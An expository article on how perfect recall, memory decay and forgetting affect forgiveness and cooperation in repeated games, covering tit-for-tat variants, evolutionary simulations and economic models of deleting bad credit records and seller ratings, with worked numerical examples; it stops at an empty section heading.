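# Perfect recall, memory decay and forgiveness in artificial agents

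## Cooperation, forgiveness and the ways an agent can remember

An artificial agent is a program that acts on its own over many steps, often dealing repeatedly with the same people or programs. It can keep an exact record of everything a partner has done, whereas people's memories of old slights blur and fade. Game theorists have long studied how two parties keep cooperating over many dealings, and how cooperation recovers after one of them breaks it. This work now also applies to agents built on large language models, which read their past dealings as a transcript. The central question is whether an agent that remembers everything will still forgive.

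In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a longer memory builds trust between agents or whether a perfect record of the past traps them in retaliation. In their experiments, longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, while cooperation stayed at 95% or more in the other ten, so a longer memory does not always build trust. Forgiveness here means returning to cooperation with a partner who has defected. An agent can forgive in this sense without having any feelings about the partner.

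### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory is based on one game, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Two players who meet once and care only about their own points will both defect and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

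Repetition changes the calculation, because a player who defects today can lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow. It matters that the players don't know which round is the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains that in a game of known length, both players have reason to defect in the final round, so cooperating in the round before it brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. (In practice, people mostly ignore this argument until the last few rounds.) Theorists therefore usually assume that the game continues after each round with some probability p, which they call the shadow of the future.

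How large p must be depends on how the partner responds to a defection. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. A player who defects against it gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round. The expected loss is 2p/(1 − p), which exceeds the gain when p is above one half. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player can defect against it once, then restore mutual cooperation by cooperating through one round of punishment. This gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round, so it lowers the player's expected score only when p is above two thirds. Even when neither player makes mistakes, the more forgiving strategy therefore needs a longer expected relationship to deter defection. A large p does not guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect are also each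 making the best reply to the other.

Tit-for-tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the early 1980s invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated game. It scored highest, and did so again in a second tournament whose 63 entrants knew the results of the first. Axelrod thought its forgiveness was one reason, since an unforgiving rule can never get back to 3 points a round with a partner that has defected once. Grim trigger came seventh in the first tournament, according to the documentation of the Axelrod library, a public collection of strategy programs. Researchers have since become less enthusiastic about tit-for-tat. It finished fourteenth of fifty in the rerun closest to Axelrod's design, and how well any rule does depends on which other rules it meets.

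### Mistakes, retaliation and generosity

Axelrod's tournaments left out noise, meaning mistakes in carrying out or perceiving a move, so that a cooperative partner sometimes seems to defect. With noise, tit-for-tat players score poorly against each other. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, cooperate until A defects by accident in round 10. In round 11, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 12 they swap roles, and they keep alternating, each earning 5 points and 0 points in turn, for an average of 2.5. Only another mistake ends the alternation, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. Over a long game the average falls to (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both players chose their moves by coin toss. This holds for any error rate above zero and below one half, although a lower rate delays the decline.

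Two grim-trigger players do worse. After A defects by accident, B never cooperates again. B's defection makes A stop cooperating too, and from round 12 both earn about 1 point a round.

Generous tit-for-tat deals with the problem by letting some defections pass. It cooperates after every cooperation, and after a defection it cooperates with a fixed probability g. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the value that Per Molander derived in 1985, the most generous one that does not invite exploitation:

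g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Here T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), R the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), P the payoff for mutual defection (1) and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). The two terms come to one third and one half, so g is one third. Each term is the highest g at which one way of exploiting the rule does no better than steady cooperation in a long game. A partner that defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 if the rule retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. At g = 1/3 the expected loss is 2, which cancels the gain. A partner that always defects gets 5 points when the rule forgives and 1 when it does not, so at g = 1/2 it would average 3, the same as by cooperating.

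With g at one third, an accidental defection between two generous players leads on average to two retaliations before one of them lets a defection pass. As errors become rare, their average score approaches the full 3 points. The right amount of forgiveness also depends on how much a player gives up by cooperating. In the donation game, a version of the dilemma in which a player gives up c to provide the partner with b, the formula reduces to 1 − c/b. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) gives the same value for the strategy. If c is a fifth of b, an agent can forgive four defections in five. In a tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran, the generous rule came second in average score but eighteenth in matches won, according to Axelrod's *Overview of past Tournaments*. A rule of this kind seldom outscores its partner,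 but it earns points by sustaining cooperation.

Generosity stops helping when moves go wrong almost half the time, because a partner's conduct then carries almost no information and the best reply is always to defect. At moderate levels of noise, a longer memory can also help. In a tournament that altered each move with a 10% chance, tit-for-tat came sixth of 21. It lost to tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and to two versions of Downing, a program that estimates from the play so far how much its partner responds to its moves. This gives some support for keeping records, since an agent that remembers only the last move cannot tell a slip by a reliable partner from another defection by an unreliable one.

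### What an agent keeps, and what it does with it

The strategies described so far differ in how they forgive, but they cannot be ordered by how much they remember. Schmid and colleagues treat a strategy as a rule that an agent applies to a record of past play, and they sort players by what that record contains. An unconditional player keeps no record, a reactive player keeps the partner's last move, and a "memory-1" player keeps the last move of both. A larger record allows every rule that a smaller one allows, and more. For example, an agent with a complete history can still play tit-for-tat or its generous variant by consulting only the latest entry.

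Grim trigger, the least forgiving of these strategies, needs very little memory. The Axelrod library's version checks the partner's whole history for a defection and is listed as having infinite memory. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) represents the same strategy as a machine with two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A single defection by the partner moves the machine permanently into the defecting state, so it stores only whether the partner has ever defected, not when or how often. A third version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looks only at the previous round and cooperates only if both players cooperated in it. Once this agent has retaliated, its own defection in the previous round makes it defect again, so it continues to punish the partner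 even though it no longer remembers the original offence.

Four kinds of memory recur in the research on artificial agents.

A verbatim log is an exact, complete record of past moves that does not fade. Software keeps this kind of record by default. Liu and colleagues contrast it with human memory, which keeps sparse, compressed traces.

A window shows the last L rounds exactly and nothing older, where L is the history length. A defection counts in full until it drops out of the window, after which it no longer counts.

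Under decay, each past event counts for less as it ages. In the usual exponential form, an event of age t has weight d to the power t, with d between 0 and 1. An event loses half its weight in ln 0.5 divided by ln d rounds, which is about 3.1 rounds for d = 0.8 and 69 for d = 0.99. An agent that tracks the weighted share of defections does not need to store individual events. It can keep two running totals, one for defections and one for all rounds, and multiply both by d each round before adding the new event. An agent with a verbatim log can apply the same weights when it reads the log. Both agents will then behave identically, so an observer cannot tell from behavior alone whether the decay is in an agent's memory or in its decision rule.

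Erasure means removing or replacing chosen records at a given moment. Liu and colleagues did this when they overwrote most of an agent's visible history with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. If the records are removed and not replaced, the agent does what it does by default when it has no usable memory of its partner. Tit-for-tat cooperates by default, but an agent that defects by default does not become more forgiving when its records are erased.

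### A worked example

Suppose a partner defects in the first 50 rounds and cooperates in every round after that. The agent cooperates whenever the weighted share of defections in its memory is below 0.2. How many rounds must the partner cooperate before the agent cooperates again?

With a verbatim log, every round has equal weight. After n cooperative rounds, the share of defections is 50/(50 + n), which is exactly 0.2 at n = 200, so the agent forgives after 201. A ten-round window holds at most ten of the 50 defections. After eight cooperative rounds, two defections remain, a share of exactly 0.2, and the agent forgives after the ninth. With decay at d = 0.8, the share after n cooperative rounds is almost exactly 0.8 to the power n. That is 0.21 after seven rounds and 0.17 after eight, so the agent forgives after eight.

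| Memory | Rule for cooperating | Cooperative rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim log | Share of defections below 0.2 | 201 |
| Ten-round window | Share of defections below 0.2 | 9 |
| Decay, d = 0.8 | Weighted share below 0.2 | 8 |
| Verbatim log | Tit-for-tat | 1 |
| Verbatim log | Grim trigger | Never |
| Ten-round window on the partner's moves | No defection in view | 10 |

Under this rule, an agent that keeps a log punishes its partner for longer the more often the partner has defected. After a hundred defections, the partner would need 401 rounds to be forgiven, while the figures for the window and for decay would not change. The partner also loses more than the number of rounds suggests, because in each of the 201 rounds it cooperates with a defector and earns nothing, and few partners would keep cooperating that long.

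The example favors forgetting in one respect, because it assumes that the partner starts cooperating first. If both players use the share rule and each has just defected for 50 rounds, neither will start to cooperate, whether they keep logs, windows or decaying records. Even when old defections fade, new ones replace them. Cooperation can resume only if one player cooperates despite the other's record, as generous tit-for-tat does at random, or if both records are wiped and both players cooperate by default.

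In the reverse case, the partner cooperates for 1,000 rounds and then begins to defect. The agent with the full log keeps cooperating until the 250th defection, because the partner's earlier cooperation keeps the share of defections below 0.2 until then. The agent with the ten-round window stops cooperating after two defections, and the agent with decaying memory stops after one. A complete record can thus make an agent far too lenient, while a short one can make it too quick to stop cooperating. A partner that knows how fast a decaying record fades can also exploit it by timing its defections.

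Changing an agent's rule while keeping the same history affects the result more than any change of memory in the table. Given the same history, tit-for-tat forgives after one cooperative round and grim trigger never does. Even a small difference between rules can have this effect. The Axelrod library contains a strategy named Forgiver that reads the full history and defects if the partner has defected in more than 10% of all rounds. In the example, it would take 450 cooperative rounds to forgive. Forgiving Tit For Tat, also in the library, uses the same history and the same 10% threshold, but defects only if the partner's latest move was also a defection, so it forgives after one cooperative round. Whether an agent forgives therefore depends on its rule as well as its memory. If an experiment lengthens an agent's memory and cooperation falls, the result reflects both the memory and the rule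 the agent applied to it.

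## Evolutionary models: when forgetful strategies cooperate more

In evolutionary models, the agents' rules can change as well as their memory. The modeller sets how much the agents can remember, lets many rules that fit within that memory play each other, and makes the higher-earning rules more common. Agents with short memories cooperate most in some of these models, while forgetting destroys cooperation in others. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how harsh the agents' rule is at the start and what an agent does when it has no memory to go on.

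### How strategies spread

Many of the models use the replicator equation. If a strategy makes up a share x of the population and earns f on average against everyone in it, and the population as a whole earns an average of F, the share changes at the rate x(f − F). A strategy therefore spreads as long as it earns more than the average. In other models, one agent at a time compares its payoff with another agent's and copies the other's strategy with a probability that rises with how much more the other earns. Occasionally an agent mutates by adopting a random new strategy.

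A strategy's payoff depends on which other strategies are present, so the starting mix matters. Zagorsky and colleagues calculated payoffs for a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Each player moves 100 times, and 5% of moves go wrong. Tit-for-tat earns a total of 104.5 points against itself and 5.1 against a player that always defects. Constant defection earns 24.8 against tit-for-tat and 10 against itself. If these are the only two strategies, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection once it makes up about 6% of the population.

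### How long one mistake lasts

Tit-for-tat is good at displacing defectors, but two tit-for-tat players who fall into alternating defections need another mistake to get out. Suppose that each player's move goes wrong 1% of the time. A new mistake then occurs in about one round in 50. Half of these mistakes restore mutual cooperation, and the other half lead to mutual defection, from which the next mistake usually leads only back to the alternation. The expected time T until the players cooperate again therefore satisfies

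T = 50 + ½(50 + T)

which gives 150 rounds. Since a spell of mutual cooperation lasts only about 50 rounds before the next mistake, the two players both cooperate in just a quarter of all rounds.

If each player has a 10% chance of cooperating after a defection, the retaliation lasts about ten rounds instead of 150, because in each round of the alternation one player is responding to a defection and may let it pass. Both players then cooperate in about 84% of rounds. Even a 2% chance of forgiving shortens the retaliation to about 40 rounds. The players' memory is the same in every case, because they still look only at their partner's last move.

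### Forgiveness without forgetting

Zagorsky and colleagues let 26 strategies compete in the alternating game, each simple enough to run on a machine with one or two states. The most successful was Forgiver (not the Axelrod library's strategy of the same name). It cooperates until the partner defects, defects once in return, and then cooperates again whatever the partner did in the meantime. After an accidental defection, two Forgivers return to mutual cooperation within three rounds.

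They started the population from 10,000 random mixes of the 26 strategies and recorded where each mix settled. In the table, b is the benefit of receiving cooperation, and giving it always lowers the giver's payoff by 1.

| Benefit b | Settles on a mix led by Forgiver | Settles on grim trigger | Settles on always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
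| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

The first row shows one condition under which Forgiver does badly. A constant defector meets cooperation from Forgiver in every second round, so without noise it earns b/2 a round. Two Forgivers earn b − 1 each. Forgiver therefore holds out against defectors only if b is more than twice the cost. Noise raises that bar, because mistakes eat into what two Forgivers earn from each other. For an error rate e and a cost c, Zagorsky and colleagues derive the condition

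b/c > (2 + e − e²)/(1 − 2e)

which comes to about 2.3 at 5% noise and 3.6 at 20%.

Forgiver also does badly in a population full of defectors. When b is 3 and all the other players always defect, it earns more than they do only once it makes up about 64% of the population, compared with 6% for tit-for-tat. But a lone Forgiver in a population of tit-for-tat players earns 163.5 from each game, while they earn 104.5 from each other. A harsher strategy can thus drive out the defectors, after which a more forgiving one does better.

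Grim trigger and Forgiver both have two states, so a difference in memory cannot explain why only Forgiver forgives. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, instead let strategies depend on the whole history of the game. They ask which strategies have a large basin of attraction, meaning a large set of starting mixes from which the strategy takes over the population. When players are patient and mistakes are rare, no unforgiving strategy, including always defecting and grim trigger, has a basin that stays above some minimum size against every possible set of rivals.

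Win-stay lose-shift passes this test. The strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect once and then both cooperate. Forgiveness therefore benefits agents that can consult a perfect record, provided that they care enough about later rounds. Dal Bó and Pujals add that experiments have found little evidence that people play win-stay lose-shift.

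### When a short memory helps

*Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel, 2012) provides the clearest result in favour of limited memory. Its simulated agents play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. They learn how others have behaved from their own games and their neighbours' experience, but each agent can process only its last h interactions. When h is very small, cooperation does not emerge in the long run. With a memory of around 5 to 10 periods, the population can become largely cooperative, but with longer memories cooperation declines again.

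In the working paper of the same title, Mengel, Horvath and Kovářík (2010) describe evolution as selecting among altruists, defectors and conditional cooperators. They found that limited memory produces cooperation only when combined with both local interaction and information about third parties.

Long memories probably do harm here because they trap agents in mutual punishment. A conditional cooperator that defects against a defector acquires a bad record of its own. If other conditional cooperators learn that it defected, but not why, they will defect against it and acquire bad records in turn. A long memory retains all these defections, while a shorter one lets them drop out as long as the agents still cooperate with some of their neighbours. A memory of only a few interactions, however, may hold nothing about the partner the agent is about to meet. If this explanation is right, the damage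 comes from combining a long memory with a rule that treats justified and unjustified defections alike, so an agent that also recorded the reason for a defection might avoid the trap without forgetting anything.

Turker and Bingol (2021), in *Forgiveness is an Adaptation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Memory*, limit the number of partners an agent can remember and ask which of them it should forget when its memory is full. They simulate 126 agents, each with a fixed probability of cooperating. An agent tallies how often each partner has cooperated and defected with it. It refuses to play with anyone it regards as a defector, and plays with anyone it does not remember.

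The agent judges a partner by calculating (c + 1)/(c + d + 2), where c and d are the partner's cooperations and defections, and treats the partner as a defector unless the result exceeds one half. A partner that defects in the first game scores one third, so even one that cooperates 95% of the time gets no second game until the agent forgets it.

When every agent used the same method of forgetting, cooperators did better by forgetting their most cooperative partners than by forgetting the worst defectors, if they could remember less than about 90% of the population. But when agents with six different methods played in one population, those that forgot the worst defectors did best. Cooperators using this method earned more when they could remember 90% or 95% of the population than when they could remember everyone, because without forgetting they never gave a partner a second chance.

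The reversal suggests that a strategy that helps a single agent can harm cooperators as a group. If everyone forgets defectors, defectors keep finding partners. In a mixed population, an agent that gives second chances regains some good partners while others do most of the shunning. Turker and Bingol compare payoffs within a single generation and do not let successful methods spread, so their simulations do not show whether forgetting defectors would still benefit an agent once most agents did it.

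Forgetting can end an estrangement in this model partly because the agents respond to a bad record by refusing to play. A partner that nobody plays with adds no new defections to its record, so the old ones can be forgotten. If the agents responded by defecting instead, they would keep adding new defections to each other's records.

### What takes the place of a forgotten move

Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018), in *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting*, reach the opposite conclusion from Horvath and colleagues. Their simulated populations of 90 agents began evenly split among nine strategies, including always defecting, grim trigger and several relatives of tit-for-tat. Each agent played 100 games per generation, and strategies that scored well became more common over 250 generations. With perfect memory, agents in the final generation cooperated in up to 98% of games.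 Forgetting lowered that figure by an amount that depended on what agents did when they forgot.

In one version, an agent that had forgotten the last game with a partner guessed cooperation or defection with equal probability. In the other, it skipped the forgotten game and went by the most recent one it remembered. Cooperation averaged 17% with guessing and 62% with skipping across all the forgetting rates and contact patterns.

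What replaces a forgotten move strongly affects how much players cooperate. Suppose two tit-for-tat players start out cooperating, and each forgets the partner's last move 10% of the time. If each cooperates with probability a after a cooperation and g after a defection, their long-run cooperation rate is g/(1 − a + g). Players that guess the forgotten move at random have a = 0.95 and g = 0.05, so they cooperate half the time. The table adds the other replacements, with and without mistaken moves.

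| What the player puts in place of a forgotten move | Cooperation with no mistaken moves | Cooperation with 1% of moves mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing forgotten | 100% | 50% |
| Cooperation | 100% | 92% |
| An earlier move by the same partner | 100% | 50% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Defection | 0% | 8% |

Guessing a forgotten move has the same effect as noise, because it makes a player retaliate against a partner that did nothing wrong. Skipping back to an earlier move does no harm between two cooperators, since that move was also cooperation, but it does not help them recover from a mistake. Forgetting raises cooperation only when moves sometimes go wrong and the player treats a forgotten move as cooperation. The simulations by Stevens and colleagues studied forgetting as the source of error and did not include that replacement, so forgetting was unlikely to raise cooperation in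 them.

Guessing is worse still for grim trigger. In the simulations, guesses became part of the agent's history, so a single wrongly guessed defection made the agent defect from then on against a partner that had never defected.

An agent is more likely to forget its last game with a partner the more games it has played with others since. Stevens and colleagues modeled this with a forgetting curve from psychology, in which an agent remembers a game with probability 0.87 × (k + 1)^−0.22 after k other games. The probability is 68% after two other games and 52% after nine. The constants come from measurements of people, and the simulations also tried higher and lower rates of forgetting.

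Agents that meet a few partners often should therefore forget less of what matters, and the simulations support this. In the even pattern, an agent met each of ten neighbours ten times. In the most uneven pattern, which matched data on human contacts, it met one neighbour 33 times and two others once each. With guessing, cooperation at one forgetting rate fell by 85% under even contact and by 71% under uneven contact. With skipping, uneven contact reduced the loss by up to 53 percentage points.

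### Mixing up partners

An agent can also remember a defection perfectly but blame the wrong partner. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) study agents that play several partners at once. The crosstalk rate is the probability, on each move, that an agent responds to its current partner as it would have responded to the previous one. If everyone else plays tit-for-tat, one constant defector eventually turns the whole population to defection, at any crosstalk rate above zero and on any network.

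Generous tit-for-tat can contain the damage. When players had a one-third chance of forgiving a defection and the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, only the defector's neighbours lost much. In a group of 16, the generous players still earned more than the defector at crosstalk rates of up to 41% when everyone played everyone, and up to 85% when each agent played only its two neighbours on a circle.

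Reiter and colleagues looked for the level of generosity that gives cooperators the largest advantage over a lone defector, and found that it rises and then falls as crosstalk becomes more common. Without crosstalk the level is zero, because tit-for-tat does best. When crosstalk is rare, a little forgiveness stops defection from spreading to innocent partners. When crosstalk is common, the players can no longer stop the spread, and they do better to forgive less so that the defector earns less from them.

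Later simulations in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) did not fix the amount of spillover in advance. Agents learned whether to let one game affect the other, and those with two different partners still cooperated less than agents with one game each. An experiment with 316 students in Britain had similar results. An artificial agent that logs each move under the right partner avoids this confusion, so it does not need the extra forgiveness.

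### Why longer memory can support cooperation

In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (2017), Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues looked for strategies that cooperate with their own kind, recover from mistakes and retaliate against defection for k rounds. They proved that only one family, the all-or-none strategies, meets all three requirements. These strategies cooperate only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or everyone defected. With k = 1, the strategy is win-stay lose-shift.

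Remembering more rounds lets these players punish for longer. In a game where cooperation costs c and gives the partner b, a player who defects once saves c, then loses b − c in each of the k rounds of mutual defection that follow. The loss is at least as large as the gain if b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k, so the ratio must be at least 2 with one remembered round and at least 1.5 with two. In simulations, as predicted, cooperation rose sharply above a ratio of 1.5 among players that could remember two rounds, while those that could remember only one needed a ratio above 2 to cooperate much.

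The punishment also has a fixed end, unlike a lasting grudge. After k rounds of defecting together, both players see k matching rounds and resume cooperating at the same time. This works only because they know when each move occurred. When Hilbe and colleagues gave players a coarser record, showing how often each side had cooperated in up to three past rounds but not when, remembering more rounds no longer raised cooperation substantially. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society* (2024) reports a similar finding from newer work, in which strategies based on the partner's full behaviour did better than those that only counted cooperative moves.

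Counts can still be useful in other settings. When memory length can mutate, players in two-person games evolve longer memories and cooperate more, even if they keep only counts and remembering lowers their payoff. A longer count lets them detect a partner that rarely defects. The advantage nearly disappears when the whole population plays a single game together, because punishing one defector then means withholding cooperation from everyone.

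An agent can hold off defectors without a long memory. Hilbe and colleagues point out that a player who remembers one round and forgives each defection with probability 1/(k + 1) will retaliate against a constant defector for k rounds on average. This player resists defectors at the same benefit-to-cost ratio as the all-or-none strategy with k rounds of memory. But it is indirectly vulnerable, because unconditional cooperators earn just as much among such players and can drift in, and defectors can exploit those cooperators once they are common. All-or-none players keep unconditional cooperators out by exploiting anyone who forgives immediately.

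Longer memory brings its own coordination problem. According to *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025), all-or-none players cooperate with each other only if they have the same memory length. Remembering more than two rounds may also add little. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), strategies with two rounds of memory could resolve even a game in which each player gets 1 point for mutual cooperation, while a lone defector gets 41 and the partner loses 40.

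### Remembering payoffs instead of moves

Agents in these models may also need memory to choose a strategy. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) varies how many of their own past payoffs agents consider when they decide whether to copy someone else's strategy. Every agent responds only to its partner's last move.

If agents compare their average payoffs over all games, a generous population can resist a defector as long as g, the chance of forgiving a defection, is below 1 − c/(pb), where p is the probability that the game continues. If they compare only payoffs from the last round, the limit becomes 1 − 1/(2p), which is at most one half. A defector whose partner has just forgiven it earns b in that round, more than the b − c that cooperators get, so others imitate it. Cooperators can prevent this only by retaliating more often than they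 forgive.

In simulations where the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, agents cooperated 52% of the time if they compared average payoffs and 37% if they compared only their last payoffs. When the benefit was ten times the cost, the rates were 98% and 51%. Remembering two or three payoffs brought cooperation most of the way up to the higher rates. Poor memory of payoffs therefore leads agents to adopt less forgiving rules, however well they remember what their partners did.

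### Whether forgetting can stand in for a forgiving rule

A tit-for-tat player that forgets its partner's last move with probability g, and cooperates whenever it forgets, behaves exactly like generous tit-for-tat. If it guesses or defects instead, the equivalence no longer holds and forgetting creates new conflicts.

Whether forgetting increases cooperation also depends on how it happens. Remembering only a fixed window of recent moves does not end a feud in which new defections keep replacing the old ones. Random memory lapses can end such a feud because they sometimes lead one player to cooperate even though the other defected recently.

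Where forgetting helps, an agent with a complete record could get the same benefit by forgiving at random, and it could vary how often it forgives. It could forgive more readily when the benefit of cooperation is large, or when a partner has defected only once in two hundred rounds, and stop forgiving a partner that defects every time. An agent that has lost the record has to treat both partners alike. The evolutionary case for forgetting is therefore strongest when the agent's rule is very harsh and nobody can change it, such as a rule of refusing to deal with a partner again after one bad first meeting.

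## Economic models of deleting bad records

An agent that deals with the same partner for a long time can gain by overlooking a defection, because it shares in the benefit if cooperation returns. Lenders seldom have this incentive. A lender who reads a stranger's record cares only about the loan at hand and will refuse it if it is likely to lose money, even when lending would help the borrower and later lenders. No single lender can make the others more forgiving, but a government can decide how long a bad record lasts.

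Credit bureaus collect borrowers' histories for lenders to read. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them report a bankruptcy for up to ten years and other bad information for up to seven. Elul and Gottardi (2015), in *Bankruptcy*, found time limits of some kind in over 90% of the 113 countries that had credit bureaus in 2007. Borrowers know when a default will disappear from their record and can plan around it. Repaying a loan corresponds to cooperating and defaulting to defecting, except that some borrowers default only because they have no money.

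### How a cleared record can restore an incentive

Elul and Gottardi model entrepreneurs who need a new loan of 1 unit in every period. A project returns R if it succeeds. If it fails, it returns nothing, and the entrepreneur defaults and owes nothing further. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed. Risky ones succeed with probability πh if they make an effort, which costs them c, and with a lower probability πl if they don't. Lenders see only the credit history, so they charge everyone with the same history the same rate.

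In Elul and Gottardi's model, only risky entrepreneurs default, so a lender who sees a default knows that the borrower is risky. In their numerical example, a successful project returns 3 for each unit lent, and an effort costing 0.15 raises a risky entrepreneur's chance of success from 33.33% to 43%. If the borrower makes the effort, a lender who knows the borrower is risky must ask for 1/0.43, or about 2.33, to break even, which leaves the borrower 0.67 after a success. Effort adds 9.67 percentage points to the chance of getting that 0.67, which is worth about 0.065, so the borrower won't make an effort that costs 0.15. Without effort, the project's expected return is slightly less than the 1 unit lent, so nobody makes the loan.

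Deleting the default changes this calculation, though cancelling the old debt does not. Lenders can then no longer tell the borrower from people who have never defaulted. If half of the people with clean records are safe, lenders break even at about 1.40. A risky borrower keeps 1.60 after a success, so effort is worth 0.155, just more than it costs. The borrower also regains a good reputation, and the risk of losing it is another reason to make the effort.

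Against this, a borrower who expects the bureau to delete a default has less reason to avoid one. Elul and Gottardi represent the policy by q, the probability that the bureau drops a default as soon as it happens. A risky borrower makes an effort if

c/(πh − πl) ≤ R − r + β[v(after a success) − q·v(now)]

where r is the repayment the lender asks for, v is the value of future borrowing at a given reputation, and β is the weight the borrower gives to the next period. A higher q lowers the right-hand side, because failure costs the borrower less. A better reputation raises it, mainly by lowering r. Actual laws delete defaults after a fixed time, but a higher q has much the same effect as a shorter limit.

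Deleting defaults increases total output, net of the cost of effort, when the second effect outweighs the first. Elul and Gottardi show that this can happen if effort is not too costly and there are enough safe borrowers. It also helps if borrowers are patient and if projects run without effort lose little compared with what other projects earn. In their example, when 5% of new entrepreneurs are safe, the best policy is to delete a default with probability 0.635. If safe entrepreneurs also fail 5% of the time, the best probability rises to 0.69, because deletion then helps some of them as well. When effort is very costly, the best policy is to delete nothing. Deleting every default is best only under strict conditions.

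The case for deleting bad records also depends on borrowers sometimes defaulting through bad luck. If effort guaranteed success, borrowers would default only when they had made no effort, and deletion would never help. The case for generous tit-for-tat depends on noise in much the same way.

Lenders would not delete the records voluntarily. A lender who knew which borrowers had defaulted could avoid them and lend to the rest, while competitors without that knowledge bore the losses. Risky borrowers get the lower rate that restores their incentive only because lenders cannot identify the safe borrowers, so Elul and Gottardi conclude that the government has to impose the limit on records.

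### When people's quality changes

A risky borrower in that model stays risky for life, but in *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) a seller's quality can change. Each seller's product costs 1 to supply and is worth θ to buyers if the seller is currently good, and nothing if the seller is bad. A seller's quality is randomly redrawn from time to time, at a rate ϕ, and the new quality is good with probability μ. Buyers leave an honest rating after each purchase. The interesting case is a poor market, where μθ is below 1 and buyers will not pay enough to cover the supply cost of a seller they know nothing about.

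With an unlimited record, trade in a poor market eventually dies out. Every good seller at some point turns bad, makes a sale and gets a bad rating. As that rating ages, the seller may well have become good again, and at age t buyers put the chance at

μ(1 − e^(−ϕt))

This rises towards μ but never exceeds it, so buyers never again offer enough to cover the seller's cost. Without a sale, the seller cannot earn a new rating, and in time this happens to every seller. The market collapses even if buyers knew every seller's quality at the start.

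Each buyer here reads the record correctly and is right to refuse a seller with an old bad rating. But a purchase from such a seller also reveals whether the seller has recovered, and later buyers can use that information without taking the risk themselves. Individual buyers therefore try too few of these sellers. Deleting old bad ratings makes these sellers indistinguishable from others with no rating, and the average quality of unrated sellers is high enough for buyers to take the risk.

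Suppose that a good product is worth 2, each seller has about one opportunity a month to sell, and each seller's quality is redrawn at random every ten months on average, with a 40% chance of being good. An unknown seller's product is then worth 0.8 on average. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's equations give the following limits for this market.

| Kind of rating | How long it should last |
|---|---|
| Bad, shortest time that allows trade | About 0.5 months |
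| Bad, time that gives the largest total gain | About 6.9 months |
| Good, longest time that allows trade if bad ratings last 6.9 months | About 1.6 months |

A seller whose bad rating disappears after 6.9 months has only a 20% chance of being good, so the next sale loses money on average for the buyer and seller combined. Buyers still pay enough, because about 80% of unrated sellers are good if the market keeps no good ratings. Deleting bad ratings within two weeks would let in so many bad sellers that buyers would stop paying, while keeping them for years would shut out too many sellers who have become good again.

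Good ratings do harm in this market because they make unrated sellers look worse by comparison, and those sellers may then be unable to sell at all. A seller with a good rating also keeps selling and earns another before the first expires. A seller with a bad rating makes no sales, so the rating expires without being replaced.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that this reverses Elul and Gottardi's advice to delete records of defaults and keep records of repayments indefinitely. In Elul and Gottardi's model, a record of repayments gives risky borrowers a reputation worth protecting, and deleting it would only weaken their incentives. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main model, sellers cannot affect their quality, so good ratings do not motivate them. The market lacks buyers willing to try a seller without a rating, and long-lasting good ratings make buyers less willing to do so.

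Both models favor deleting bad records eventually, but the two recommendations partly concern different markets. In Elul and Gottardi's model, forgetting helps only if average quality is reasonably high, whereas Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that a high-quality market can work under a wide range of policies, including no ratings at all. The recommendations conflict most where average quality is low and people can also influence their own quality. When Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo added effort to their model, the same kind of policy still worked, but only if the effort was not too burdensome and for a narrower range of retention times.

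Keeping records for longer can also backfire when they don't include product quality. In Kaya and Roy's *Market Screening with Limited Records* (2020), buyers see only whether a seller made a sale in each of the last few periods. A seller with a good product can stand out by refusing a low price and forgoing a sale for one period. Once that gap drops off the record, the seller may have to do it again. A longer record lets these sellers forgo fewer sales, but it also gives sellers of bad products more reason to copy the tactic. As the record gets longer, the total gains from trade first rise and then fall.

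### Why an exact record of fixed length can fail

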